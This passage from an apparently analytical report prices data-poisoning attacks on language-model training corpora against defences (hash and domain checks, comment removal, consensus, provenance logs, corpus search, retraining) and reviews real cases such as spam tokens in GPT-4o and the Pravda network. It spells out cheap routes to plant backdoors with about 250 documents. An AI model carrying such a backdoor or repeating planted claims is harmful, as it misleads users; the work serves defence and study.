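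*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and three partner agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, gives official advice on the problem. It is written mainly for organisations that use AI in their own work, such as defence contractors. For image lists and Wikipedia, it repeats the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed. For crawled data, it recommends trusting only what many websites agree on, and it advises organisations that can't afford to check the data not to use it for now. The agencies also concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering at this scale.

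One of their suggestions, adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, looks weaker now that Souly and colleagues have found that 250 poisoned documents still planted a backdoor when the corpus was more than twenty times larger.

### Has the domain changed hands?

A domain's public registration record usually shows when the domain was last registered. If that was after a dataset listed it, a stranger may now control the domain.

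Checking domain registration dates as well as hashes could keep much of the data that hash checks alone discard from image datasets. Enforcing hashes on CC-3M would discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online, because honest sites had altered their files. A developer could discard a file only if both its hash and its domain's registration date had changed. That would probably lose very little good data, since Carlini and colleagues found both changes on only three of the CC-3M domains with more than ten images.

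The agencies' advice is much more expensive to follow. They want dataset publishers to download their data again periodically and remove or review anything that has changed. In LAION-400M, 183 million images changed within nine months, and paying people $15 an hour to review each one for a minute would cost about $46 million.

The check is less useful for crawled text. It would catch a stranger who bought the lapsed bicycle guide, and the developer could keep the text that Common Crawl copied before the sale. But the buyer could start a new website for about the same price, and a new site has no earlier owner to compare with. Someone who bought a domain from its owner before it lapsed would also get past a check on registration dates.

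The check would also raise many false alarms. The lapsed names that people re-register each year equal about 6% of all registered names. At that rate, the check would each year flag about two million of the 33.1 million domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 release, and most of the buyers would have nothing to do with poisoning. Looking up all 33.1 million domains would take 18 hours at 500 address lookups a second, the limit Carlini and colleagues set themselves, and registration records are usually slower to collect.

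### Comparing one crawl with the next

Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. The computing is cheap. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted 8 to 10 terabytes of text, or roughly two trillion tokens, from each of three Common Crawl releases. If the comparison costs about as much as deduplication, checking one release against another would cost a few hundred dollars.

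Deciding what to do with the result is harder. A new comment on the bicycle guide could be an attack or a reader's correction. Between 23% and 36% of the pages in recent releases had addresses new to Common Crawl, so there was no earlier copy to compare them with.

A developer could hold back new text until a later crawl found it still there. Waiting works for Wikipedia snapshots because volunteers review the edits during the delay, but nobody will remove an attacker's comment from a neglected page. A delay also wouldn't deter attackers who have their own websites, since another six months of hosting for the four sites in the earlier estimate would cost $120. The developer would lose the newest text, which matters most for news and software.

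The histories of many pages together may be more useful than the history of any single page. If thousands of unrelated pages that hadn't changed in years all gained a comment on the same subject in one month, they would stand out even if each comment looked harmless. An attacker could spread the comments over a longer period, but that would delay the attack and give site owners more time to delete them.

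### Giving strangers' text less weight

A developer who labels comments during extraction knows which words probably came from the page's owner and which from visitors. If the corpus is filtered like FineWeb, an attacker can use software to post 4,000 comments for about $40. Removing all the comments would block this attack, the cheapest one, but the attacker could instead put enough pages on their own websites for only about $160.

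A milder option is to keep the pages but give them less weight. Hu and colleagues mention this for anonymous web text, since filters would need near-perfect recall to stop their attack. Graf and colleagues propose it for pages where anyone can post without an account.

If a developer keeps only a random tenth of the pages with open comments, an attacker needs ten times as many posts, the same increase as from a filter with 90% recall. The cost of the software campaign against Dolma 3 then rises from $63 to $630. Pages with open comments make up about 0.8% of a Common Crawl release, so the developer loses about 0.7% of all pages and pays almost nothing for computing. This compares well with the poison filters because it doesn't depend on recognising the poison. Attackers can still register accounts on sites that require them, and sampling those sites' pages in the same way would raise the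 loss to about 3% of all pages.

The loss would fall unevenly. Hobbyists' sites, where readers correct each other, are more likely to have open comments than company sites.

### Does agreement between sites help?

The agencies recommend consensus as the main defence for crawled data. Their example, which comes from Carlini and colleagues, is to trust a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one.

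Requiring the same data to appear on several sites works best if the list of sites is fixed. Someone attacking an old image dataset can't add new addresses to it, and would have to buy several listed domains that happened to carry the same picture. On the open web, an attacker can create as many sites as the rule requires. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as many.

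The table gives the price of making one claim appear on enough sites. The prices are based on one cent per comment, $41 to run a new website for six months, and $2,700 for a domain with a good history, the average paid by the criminal group that Infoblox described. They also depend on the developer counting sites before filtering, every comment staying up, and Common Crawl visiting every page.

| Sites that must agree | Comments on other people's sites | New websites | Established domains |
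|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.14 | $410 | $27,000 |
| 100 | $1.40 | $4,100 | $270,000 |
| 1,000 | $14 | $41,000 | $2.7 million |

An attacker can beat the consensus rule almost for free by posting comments, because the sites they appear on really do have different owners. An attacker who needs 250 comments in the corpus would already spread them across many sites, so a 100-site rule might add nothing to the cost. The rule helps only if the developer removes comments first. It becomes expensive to beat if the developer also ignores new sites, but then honest new sites don't count either.

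The developer would also have to identify the claims on each page. A caption is easy to compare, but a web page may contain dozens of claims, and a document that plants a gibberish backdoor may contain none. Having a 32-billion-parameter model read the whole Dolma 3 mix and give short answers would cost about $510,000 by the earlier estimate, not including the cost of comparing sites.

The lost data is a stronger objection. If the bicycle guide is the only site that explains how to repair an unusual chain, a consensus rule would delete the explanation but keep a popular myth. People honestly disagree about whether Boeing or Airbus makes better aircraft, so a rule strict enough to stop belief manipulation on that subject would also remove much of the real debate. Consensus might be practical for a narrow set of facts, such as drug doses, but it would remove too much of an ordinary web corpus.

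### Public logs and signed records

Carlini and colleagues suggest borrowing from certificate transparency, a system in which the organisations that vouch for websites' identities record every certificate in public logs. A dataset's log could list each document's address, hash and collection time. Anyone could then check that they had received the same dataset as everyone else.

The agencies recommend a similar record for developers' own use. It would be append-only, meaning people could add entries but not alter old ones, and anyone who changed a document would have to sign the change. If the record failed a check before training, the developer would stop and audit the data.

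At 150 bytes per document, such a log would take about 580 gigabytes for the 3.87 billion documents in the Dolma 3 mix, or around 2% of the size of the text. Keeping it doesn't remove any data from the mix.

Tracking where data came from makes a different kind of attack harder from most of those described so far. An employee or intruder who swapped documents after collection would leave evidence, as would a publisher who sent one customer an altered copy. But a malicious comment that was already on the page when the crawler arrived would enter the log with a valid hash. The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their datasets contain no known compromised data, but this wouldn't cover undiscovered attacks.

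Publishing a full log also carries legal risk. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) warn in *InfiniSearch* that researchers who make training data searchable could face legal action aimed at commercial AI companies. A developer could instead publish a single hash of the log, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would let the developer prove later that nobody had rewritten the log. The European Union's public summaries are no substitute for a log, because they cover the top 10% of domains, which would probably never include a site as small as the bicycle guide.

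### Buying text from known sources

A developer can avoid the open web by licensing text from publishers. The contract identifies who supplied each document and gives the developer a contact for any problems. Licensing would shut out attackers who rely on lapsed domains or their own websites, but a licensed forum would still contain many posts by strangers.

The cost of licensing depends mainly on how much text must be replaced. Common Crawl supplies 76% of the Dolma 3 mix, or about 4.5 trillion tokens. At a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, licensing replacements would cost $4.5 million, compared with $2.75 million to train the largest Olmo 3 model. Even at a tenth of that price, licensing would cost far more than any of the checks above except reviewing images by hand or reading every page for claims. Licensing makes more sense for midtraining, which uses only 100 billion tokens. Those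 would cost $100,000 at the same $1 rate, and each token has more influence on the finished model.

### Finding the documents after an attack

If users report that a model produces gibberish after a certain odd phrase, the developer has a big advantage over a filter because they know what to look for.

One way to trace a phrase to its source is to search the corpus for it. Xu and colleagues built a compressed, searchable index that takes up 44% as much space as the original text. At 5 cents per processor-hour, indexing DCLM's 17 terabytes would cost about $1,900, and the Dolma 3 mix about $3,000. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 days on one machine or 19 hours on 1,500 machines, and would cost about $184,000 either way. Retrieving a document then takes a few seconds.

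Exact search should work well against the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, because the malicious command always contains the same web address. One search for that address should find nearly all of the roughly 500,000 documents.

The developer can then use the source records to find poison that the search missed. If the matches came from comments posted in the same month, or from sites registered on the same day, the developer can examine everything else from those sources. This could reveal a second backdoor whose trigger nobody has reported.

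Reworded poison is harder to find. The table compares tools that search for exact text with tools that look for similar text.

| Tool | What it finds | Corpus | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram mini | An exact phrase | DCLM, 17 terabytes | 12.6 days on a 128-processor machine; 7.5-terabyte index |
| OLMoTrace | Exact passages shared with a model's answer | 4.6 trillion tokens | 4.5 seconds per answer on a 64-processor machine with 40 terabytes of disk |
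| SoftMatcha 2 | Phrases close to the query | 1.4 trillion tokens | 53.8 hours to build; 21.6-terabyte index |
| InfiniSearch | Documents on the same subject in other words | 4.6 trillion tokens | 22.4-terabyte index; typically 33 seconds for the first stage of a search on a much smaller corpus |

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer, finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents containing the rarest ones. The researchers warn that a match doesn't prove the document caused the answer. Small edits can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables had been renamed. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method at ranking the true source highly.

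*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) tolerates small differences in wording. Ruckdeschel and colleagues go further by having a language model suggest related terms to search for. On a standard benchmark, these terms matched 85% of the relevant documents, up from 70% without the suggestions. But they matched 3.8 million documents per question, and only about 228 of those were relevant. After the tool narrowed and ranked the results, the top 1,000 contained 39% of the relevant documents.

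If the tool found poison at the same rate, a developer would remove about 98 of 250 poisoned documents. In the gibberish experiments, 100 documents failed to create a backdoor and 250 succeeded, so it is unclear whether a model retrained with the remaining 152 would still have one. This is only a rough guide, because the benchmark uses ordinary questions instead of poison.

### Tracing behaviour through the model

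Some methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, rather than matching its wording. Most of them use gradients and, according to *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026), usually need one or two extra passes over the training data. For the largest Olmo 3 model, each pass could cost about as much as training the model.

Nautiyal instead saves a compressed version of each gradient during training. This made fine-tuning take 2.6% longer for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% longer for one with 6.9 billion. If the same percentages held in pretraining, which is untested, this would add between $72,000 and $311,000 to the cost of training the largest Olmo 3 model. But the method was no better than simple baselines at finding planted backdoor examples, so a developer worried about poisoning has little reason to pay for it.

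Methods that compare the model's internal representations look more promising. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 250 of 5,000 examples (5%). Starting from a prompt that set off the backdoor, their method identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly, while gradient methods did poorly. Finding 250 among billions would be much harder. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a similar investigation for code-completion models, aimed at removing harmful fine-tuning data without retraining from scratch.

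All of these methods need the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers auditors who don't have it, either because an attacker deleted the poisoned files or because the developer released only the model. These auditors have to recover an unknown trigger from the model itself. Keeping an archived copy of the exact training corpus avoids that problem, and the index is of little use without that copy.

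### Whether to retrain

Deleting the documents doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The developer first has to decide whether those documents were responsible. One test is to train two small models, one with the suspicious documents and one without. Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model in about nine hours on four machines. If each machine had the usual eight H100 chips, a run would cost about $580 at $2 per chip-hour, and the pair under $1,200. A clear difference between the two models would be good evidence, but finding none would prove little, because larger models may respond differently.

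If the trigger is known, the cheapest repair is to train the model against it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, training on about 2,000 examples nearly erased the language-switching backdoor. This training leaves any undiscovered backdoor in place, so it is a better choice when the source records suggest a single, simple campaign.

Retraining from scratch would mean paying the full training cost again. A developer who saved copies of the model during training and recorded the order of the documents could restart partway through. Restarting before the first poisoned document would save little, because if 250 are scattered at random, the first should appear about 0.4% of the way through training. But a developer willing to accept a model trained on 100 of them, too few to plant the gibberish backdoor, could restart about 40% of the way through and save $1.1 million. The evidence that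 100 is too few comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters, so relying on it would be risky.

The saving is much larger if all the poison entered during midtraining. Repeating that stage would cost roughly $50,000, plus the cost of post-training the model again.

In the meantime, the developer can limit the damage without changing the model. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run than to guarantee clean training data. Once an investigation has found the attacker's web address, blocking it costs almost nothing.

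## What has reached training data in practice?

Researchers simulated most of the attacks priced so far, using their own copies of the data. Other people publish huge amounts of spam, propaganda and deliberate nonsense on the live web, and news reports often call all of it AI poisoning. Much of the evidence shows only that someone published the material or that a chatbot found it while searching, not that it entered training data.

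Suppose someone adds a false claim about chains to the bicycle repair guide. If the page gets into a training corpus, a model may learn the claim and repeat it from memory. A chatbot can also repeat the claim without having trained on it, by searching the web when a user asks about chains and summarising the page. Engineers call this retrieval, and it can happen within hours of the post. The chatbot's operator can stop it by blocking the site, but a model that learned the claim in training will keep it until someone retrains or corrects the model.

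### Search spam

Spammers were writing text for machines long before language models existed. They want their pages to rank high in search results so they can make money from the visitors, for example by showing ads or sending people to gambling sites. Because search engines treat links as a sign of quality, some spammers build link farms, groups of sites that exist mainly to link to each other and to a customer's site. Buying an expired domain saves them that work, because other sites still link to it. Other spammers publish thousands of pages, each aimed at a different search phrase.

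A criminal group traced by Infoblox paid about $2,700 each for established domains. Spammers' revenue is harder to estimate because they don't publish accounts, but a buyer at that price presumably expects to earn it back. If a gambling company paid a hypothetical $100 for each new customer, 27 customers would cover the cost of a domain. Someone poisoning training data has no such income, whereas spam gets into training data as a by-product of a business that already covers its costs.

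Google tightened its rules in March 2024. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines three kinds of abuse:

- Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed name mainly to exploit its old reputation in search. Google's example is a former medical site that a buyer fills with casino pages.
- Scaled content abuse means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or programs write them.
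- Site reputation abuse means placing outside material on a respected site, with little oversight from its owner, to benefit from that site's ranking.

Sites that break the rules can rank lower in search results or disappear from them. In *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), Google predicted that its changes would cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 40%, and later reported a 45% cut. That figure is Google's own and includes ranking changes made since 2022, so it doesn't measure the effect of the new rules alone.

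These penalties affect search results but leave the pages online. Common Crawl chooses pages partly based on links from other sites, so its crawler may still collect a site that Google has demoted.

### Spam in a model's vocabulary

The clearest sign of spam in a leading company's data comes from the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it uses. Developers build this list before training, usually by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. A long phrase becomes one token only if it appears very often in the text used to build the list.

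Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the roughly 1,660 tokens in this vocabulary that contain more than two Chinese characters. A panel of six experts judged 773 of them (46.6%) to be polluted. Of these, 459 related to online gambling and 219 to pornography. The panel's definition of pollution was broad enough to include phrases such as "free video", but gambling and pornography alone made up 41% of the tokens examined. OpenAI was still using this vocabulary for GPT-5 in August 2025.

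The polluted tokens also caused errors. GPT-4o correctly explained 88% of the normal Chinese tokens it was tested on but only 44% of the polluted ones. It correctly repeated 96% of the normal tokens and 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which has an older vocabulary without these tokens, repeated all of them correctly.

This shows that spam was common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, but not how much of it was in the training corpus. Zhang, Wang and colleagues think the phrases appeared in the pretraining data but not in the data for later stages. Another possibility is that OpenAI filtered out the spam after building the vocabulary. The model would then have had tokens that almost never appeared in its training data, so the filtering would not have prevented the errors.

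The team also used the vocabulary to estimate what was in the corpus. Common tokens tend to enter the vocabulary early, so a token's position roughly indicates how often it appeared. From the position of one Japanese pornographic actress's name, the team estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They then mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and built a new vocabulary from it. The name landed at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in OpenAI's vocabulary. This supports the estimate but can't confirm it, because OpenAI's corpus is secret.

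They could check their method on mC4, an open multilingual corpus. They estimated that 3.13% of its Chinese text was polluted; the true figure was 2.14%. One polluted page was an ordinary news article with spam at the top and bottom, including a gambling phrase that appeared 67 times. The spam entered the corpus with a page that was otherwise worth keeping, as a planted comment would.

*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites an earlier study that found sexually explicit material on a similar share, about 2%, of the Common Crawl pages it sampled. Some of those pages will be ordinary adult sites rather than spam, and neither figure covers machine-written text in general.

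At 2%, spam is about 2,000 times as common as the 0.001% dose in some of the poisoning experiments. But spammers aren't trying to teach a model anything, and their pages don't all train it toward the same behavior. Their effect probably resembles that of the random junk in Halder and colleagues' experiments, where the damage depended on the junk's share of the corpus.

### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin news sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts it at about 150 sites, which republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It seems to have few readers, since one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Several research groups have therefore concluded that it is aimed at chatbots, a tactic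 they call LLM grooming.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, brought the network wide attention in March 2025. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers, identified them as disinformation in about 48%, and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

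NewsGuard describes the Pravda network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, and its audit doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the network's articles. The network published 3.6 million articles, but nobody has shown that more than a small fraction of them reached a chatbot through either training or retrieval.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Misinformation Review, found a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two locations, using four separate instances of each, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

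The difference between 33% and 5% probably comes largely from the questions asked. The Harvard study criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and counting some answers that flagged a claim as false. In the Harvard test, almost all the Pravda citations came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers therefore blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find little except propaganda.

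This is a good explanation of when the chatbots cite Pravda, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids, whether or not it means to, and the study acknowledges that people can create voids artificially. It also tested only 13 prompts on a single day. Neither audit provides much evidence about training, because a link to a live page shows only that the chatbot found the page.

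### Searching the corpora for Pravda

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for pages from the Pravda network (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). It found only 37 pages from the main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later figure is still only about 0.002% of the number of pages in a single Common Crawl release.

If those pages passed the filters at the same 7.2% rate as ordinary pages in the comment simulation, about 2,900 would remain, or 1.4 million tokens at an assumed 500 tokens each. That isn't negligible, since Graf and colleagues shifted a small model's preference with about 500,000 tokens. But their texts all supported one company, while the Pravda articles cover many subjects. Most of the shift in their experiment also disappeared after post-training. A developer can also remove the whole network with a list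 of its domains.

DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from the Pravda pages, because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the pages existed. It tested for older propaganda instead, by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether the model could continue the text word for word.

The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that made false claims about American laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had copied the article at least 17 times that year. The model could not reproduce articles from Reliable Recent News, a site in another Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from the site. Meta's filters may have removed the articles, or the model may have seen each one too few times to memorise it.

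Web design also affected what was captured. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, runs sites that use scripts to load their articles, so Common Crawl stored empty pages, just as it failed to capture the advertisements in the study by Graf and colleagues. But the firms also distribute press releases as plain text, and the model recited one of these, advertising a documentary from a Chinese state broadcaster, almost word for word. This suggests that paid placements can get into a commercial training corpus, though one recovered press release is not enough to estimate how often they do.

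A model can memorise an article without treating its claims as true. DFRLab showed that Llama could continue the RT article when given its opening, but not that it would make the same claims when asked about laboratories in Ukraine.

A larger search found more documents, but its results are harder to interpret. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains linked to the Pravda network and counted nearly two million documents from 2024 alone. About 2.68% of all the documents found were what Brandizzi calls hardcore propaganda. If that share held for 2024, about 53,000 of that year's documents would be hardcore propaganda. The count may include a lot of ordinary journalism, because Pravda is also the name of a long-established Slovak newspaper, and Ukrainska Pravda is a major Ukrainian news site. About two-thirds of the documents found were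 in Ukrainian or Slovak, and some dated from 2013.

This might also explain an odd result from Nemotron, a filtered corpus made by Nvidia. Brandizzi found 30 matching documents per million in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. Brandizzi suggests that subtle propaganda is getting past the filters, but well-edited newspaper articles would produce the same pattern.

Wikipedia also links to the network's sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 such links on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. The links could help crawlers find the sites, though they don't put the text of the network's articles into a Wikipedia snapshot.

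### State media in the corpus

Official media provides better evidence that propaganda can change a model, even though it may not have been written with AI in mind. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected, then searched for matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

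Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a blocklist of those domains would miss most of them.

To test the effect, the team further pretrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state news also made the answers more favourable, but less so. This shows that the content of the scripted articles had an effect beyond that of training on more Chinese.

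The experiment probably overstates the effect propaganda would have in normal training. The model had seen little Chinese before, and it saw the propaganda late in training, so only the English post-training that followed could weaken the effect.

Waight and colleagues couldn't run the same experiment on commercial models, so the evidence there is indirect. The models completed between 3% and 10% of distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests those phrases were in their training data. In a blind comparison described on the researchers' companion website, people rated a model's answer in Chinese as more favourable to China than its answer in English 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Each result could have another cause, such as a general difference in tone between languages,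 and the researchers base their conclusion on all of them together.

State media make up a small part of English corpora, but government-controlled outlets supply a growing share of that part. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) studied FineWeb pages from state-owned and publicly funded outlets, ranging from the BBC to RT. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These figures use 2025 labels for every year, but labels from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

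Most of the change between those two years came from independent outlets disappearing from the corpus, not from a surge of propaganda. All these outlets together fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Controlled outlets therefore rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the sharp drop since 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers. Each publisher that does this protects its own work but leaves propaganda with less competition, at no cost to the propagandists.

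State media make up a larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets account for nearly 60% of the state media pages in each language.

### Screening out propaganda

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde tried to remove Russian propaganda from the corpus for its 30-billion-parameter model. Tilde first blocked a list of domains that included the Pravda network and outlets banned in the European Union. It still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues.

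The topic filter removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The model trained on 77.5 billion Russian tokens, so the filter removed around 4 billion if the deleted documents were of average length. The filter was cheap because the company didn't need to decide which documents were propaganda. But it also deleted honest Russian writing on those subjects, including criticism of the war, and may have created data voids of its own.

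Judging each document separately would save more good text, but it is difficult. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A domain blocklist missed most of the results that did, because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model scored 0.73 on a measure that combines the share of propaganda caught with the share of flagged documents that are propaganda, where 1 is perfect. Smaller models often flagged pages that only discussed a narrative. Propaganda is much rarer in a full corpus, so most of the pages flagged there would not be propaganda.

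### Sabotage as protest

Some people want to make AI models worse. Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers, launched in January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They argue that regulation alone can't work because the technology has already spread around the world. Some website owners simply object to companies taking their work without permission.

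So far there is little sign of damage. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 14 documents from the service in Common Crawl, of which only about two would likely pass FineWeb's filters. Companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but no one has shown that the material changed a model.

A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI has had a more visible success. It started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted a joke story that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June, and for a time DuckDuckGo's AI search summary presented it as true. The error appears to have since been corrected. The tool retrieved recent posts from the web, so this case doesn't show that any model learned the story in training.

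The group could still matter for training, because volunteers could post for free the comments that would otherwise cost an attacker about $7,900 in wages. But a backdoor would need many volunteers to plant the same trigger, and organising them in public would give developers a good idea of what to remove. Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the group because the group's posts are clearly satire. Reddit also says its latest tools have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments.

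Activists hope that people will stop using AI if it becomes unreliable enough. The main objection is the harm to everyone else, which TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) calls a huge risk of collateral damage. The rabies story misled DuckDuckGo's users, and if faulty code got into a model, it would first harm the programmers who relied on that model. DFRLab notes that small and open developers depend more on public data and are less likely to screen it carefully, so sabotage aimed at the largest companies may do more harm to their smaller competitors.

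### The cases compared

Every case in this table involves published material. The columns show what researchers have found beyond that.

| Material | In training data | Effect of training on a model | Live search tool misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling and pornography spam | About 2% of Chinese text in mC4 | Polluted vocabulary and errors in GPT-4o | Not tested in these studies |
| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl; amount in finished corpora unclear | None shown | Yes, mostly on obscure questions |
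| RT article on laboratories | Very likely in Llama 3.1's corpus | Memorised; no change in beliefs shown | Not tested |
| Chinese state-scripted news | 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX | Shifted Llama 2 in an experiment; indirect evidence for commercial models | Not tested |
| Poison Fountain | 14 documents in Common Crawl; none confirmed in a finished corpus | None shown | None shown |
| Reddit group | None shown | None shown | Yes, DuckDuckGo |

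The table leaves out purchased image domains because the search by Carlini and colleagues found no malicious ones. It also can't include backdoors that nobody has noticed. Spam and propaganda are easy to count because their publishers want them to be seen, but someone planting a backdoor would try to hide it.

### What spam shows about screening

Search engines have fought spam for decades without getting rid of it. If Google's 45% reduction applied evenly to all spam, a spammer could make up for it by publishing 1.8 times as many pages. Automated writing makes those extra pages cheap to produce and harder to identify. Google says it can't always tell whether a program wrote a page, so its rules depend on why someone published the page, which is harder to judge than how they wrote it.

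Screening is much cheaper when the developer knows what to look for. Brandizzi's search for 306 domains took 1,482 processor-hours, or about $74 at 5 cents an hour. If the developer blocked those domains, a publisher who had to replace them would pay about $3,400 a year to register as many new .com names. But someone has to identify the domains first, and the text may already have spread to other sites.

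Knowing the language also helps developers spot polluted data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found only 17 polluted tokens among roughly 10,000 long Chinese tokens in DeepSeek's vocabulary, compared with 773 out of 1,660 in OpenAI's. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and its staff would recognise spam that outsiders could miss. For example, one polluted phrase means "green grass" but refers to pornographic software, which the researchers confirmed with a search engine. A developer who trains on a hundred languages needs this knowledge in each one.

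Google can also demote a spam page that it missed at first, which cuts off the spammer's income. A model developer can block a site from the next corpus, but this doesn't fix a model already trained on the site's pages. However, developers can filter much more strictly than a search engine because they don't have to find an answer to every user's question. The Dolma 3 team, for example, discarded 96% of the web documents it collected.

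Filtering this strict is usually enough for ordinary spam. If spam made up 2% of a corpus, a filter that removed 99% of it would leave about 0.02%, too little to do much harm. The same filter gives much less protection against a backdoor, which may need only 250 documents to get through.

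## Which side has the cost advantage, and who pays?

Planting poisoned data is cheap by every route covered so far, and so are several of the defences. The table below compares them and labels each figure as measured, simulated or assumed. Measured figures come from real prices, websites or datasets. Simulated figures come from offline tests, or from past records used to work out what an attack would have achieved. Assumed figures depend on at least one price or rate chosen for illustration, such as one cent for posting a comment by software. A figure that combines several kinds gets the weakest label that applies.

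| Route | Attacker's cost | Yield | Cheapest defence likely to work | Cost of the defence | Good data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired image domains | $60 a year (measured) | 41,000 images in LAION-400M (measured) | Discard a file if its hash and its domain's registration date have both changed | Three hours or more of domain lookups (assumed) | Almost none in CC-3M (measured) |
| Wikipedia edits before a snapshot | $4,800 by hand (assumed) | 250 articles in the snapshot (simulated) | Hold the snapshot for a day and apply corrections, which cuts success three- to fivefold (simulated) | Little beyond volunteers' time (assumed) | None (assumed) |
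| Comments posted by software | $63 (assumed) | 250 documents (simulated) | Remove comments while extracting the text | Small, with no published figure | All comments, on 3.4% of pages (measured) |
| Attacker's own websites, original text | $160 (assumed) | 250 documents (simulated) | None proven; a filter with 90% recall would multiply the attacker's cost by ten (assumed) | $1,600 to run over the Dolma 3 mix (assumed) | 0.1% of documents (assumed) |
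| Attacker's own websites, one page copied | $160 (assumed) | 1 document (simulated) | Deduplication | $900 for the Dolma 3 pool (assumed) | None beyond what developers already remove (assumed) |

These attacks don't give the attacker equivalent results. The attacker can't change an image's caption, and a poisoned Wikipedia article still has to pass the developer's filters. The 250 documents are the number needed to plant a gibberish backdoor, which is the easiest kind.

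The cheap defences use clues other than the meaning of the text, such as a hash, a registration date, or the code that marks a comment. Original pages on an attacker's own websites have few such clues, which is why that row lists no proven defence.

### Planting 250 documents through comments

In the attacker's formula, F + (n/p) × c, n is 250, p is about 4% for pages that accept comments, and c is one cent if software does the posting. The $63 in the table leaves out F, the cost of writing and testing the software. If that takes a programmer 40 hours at $50 an hour:

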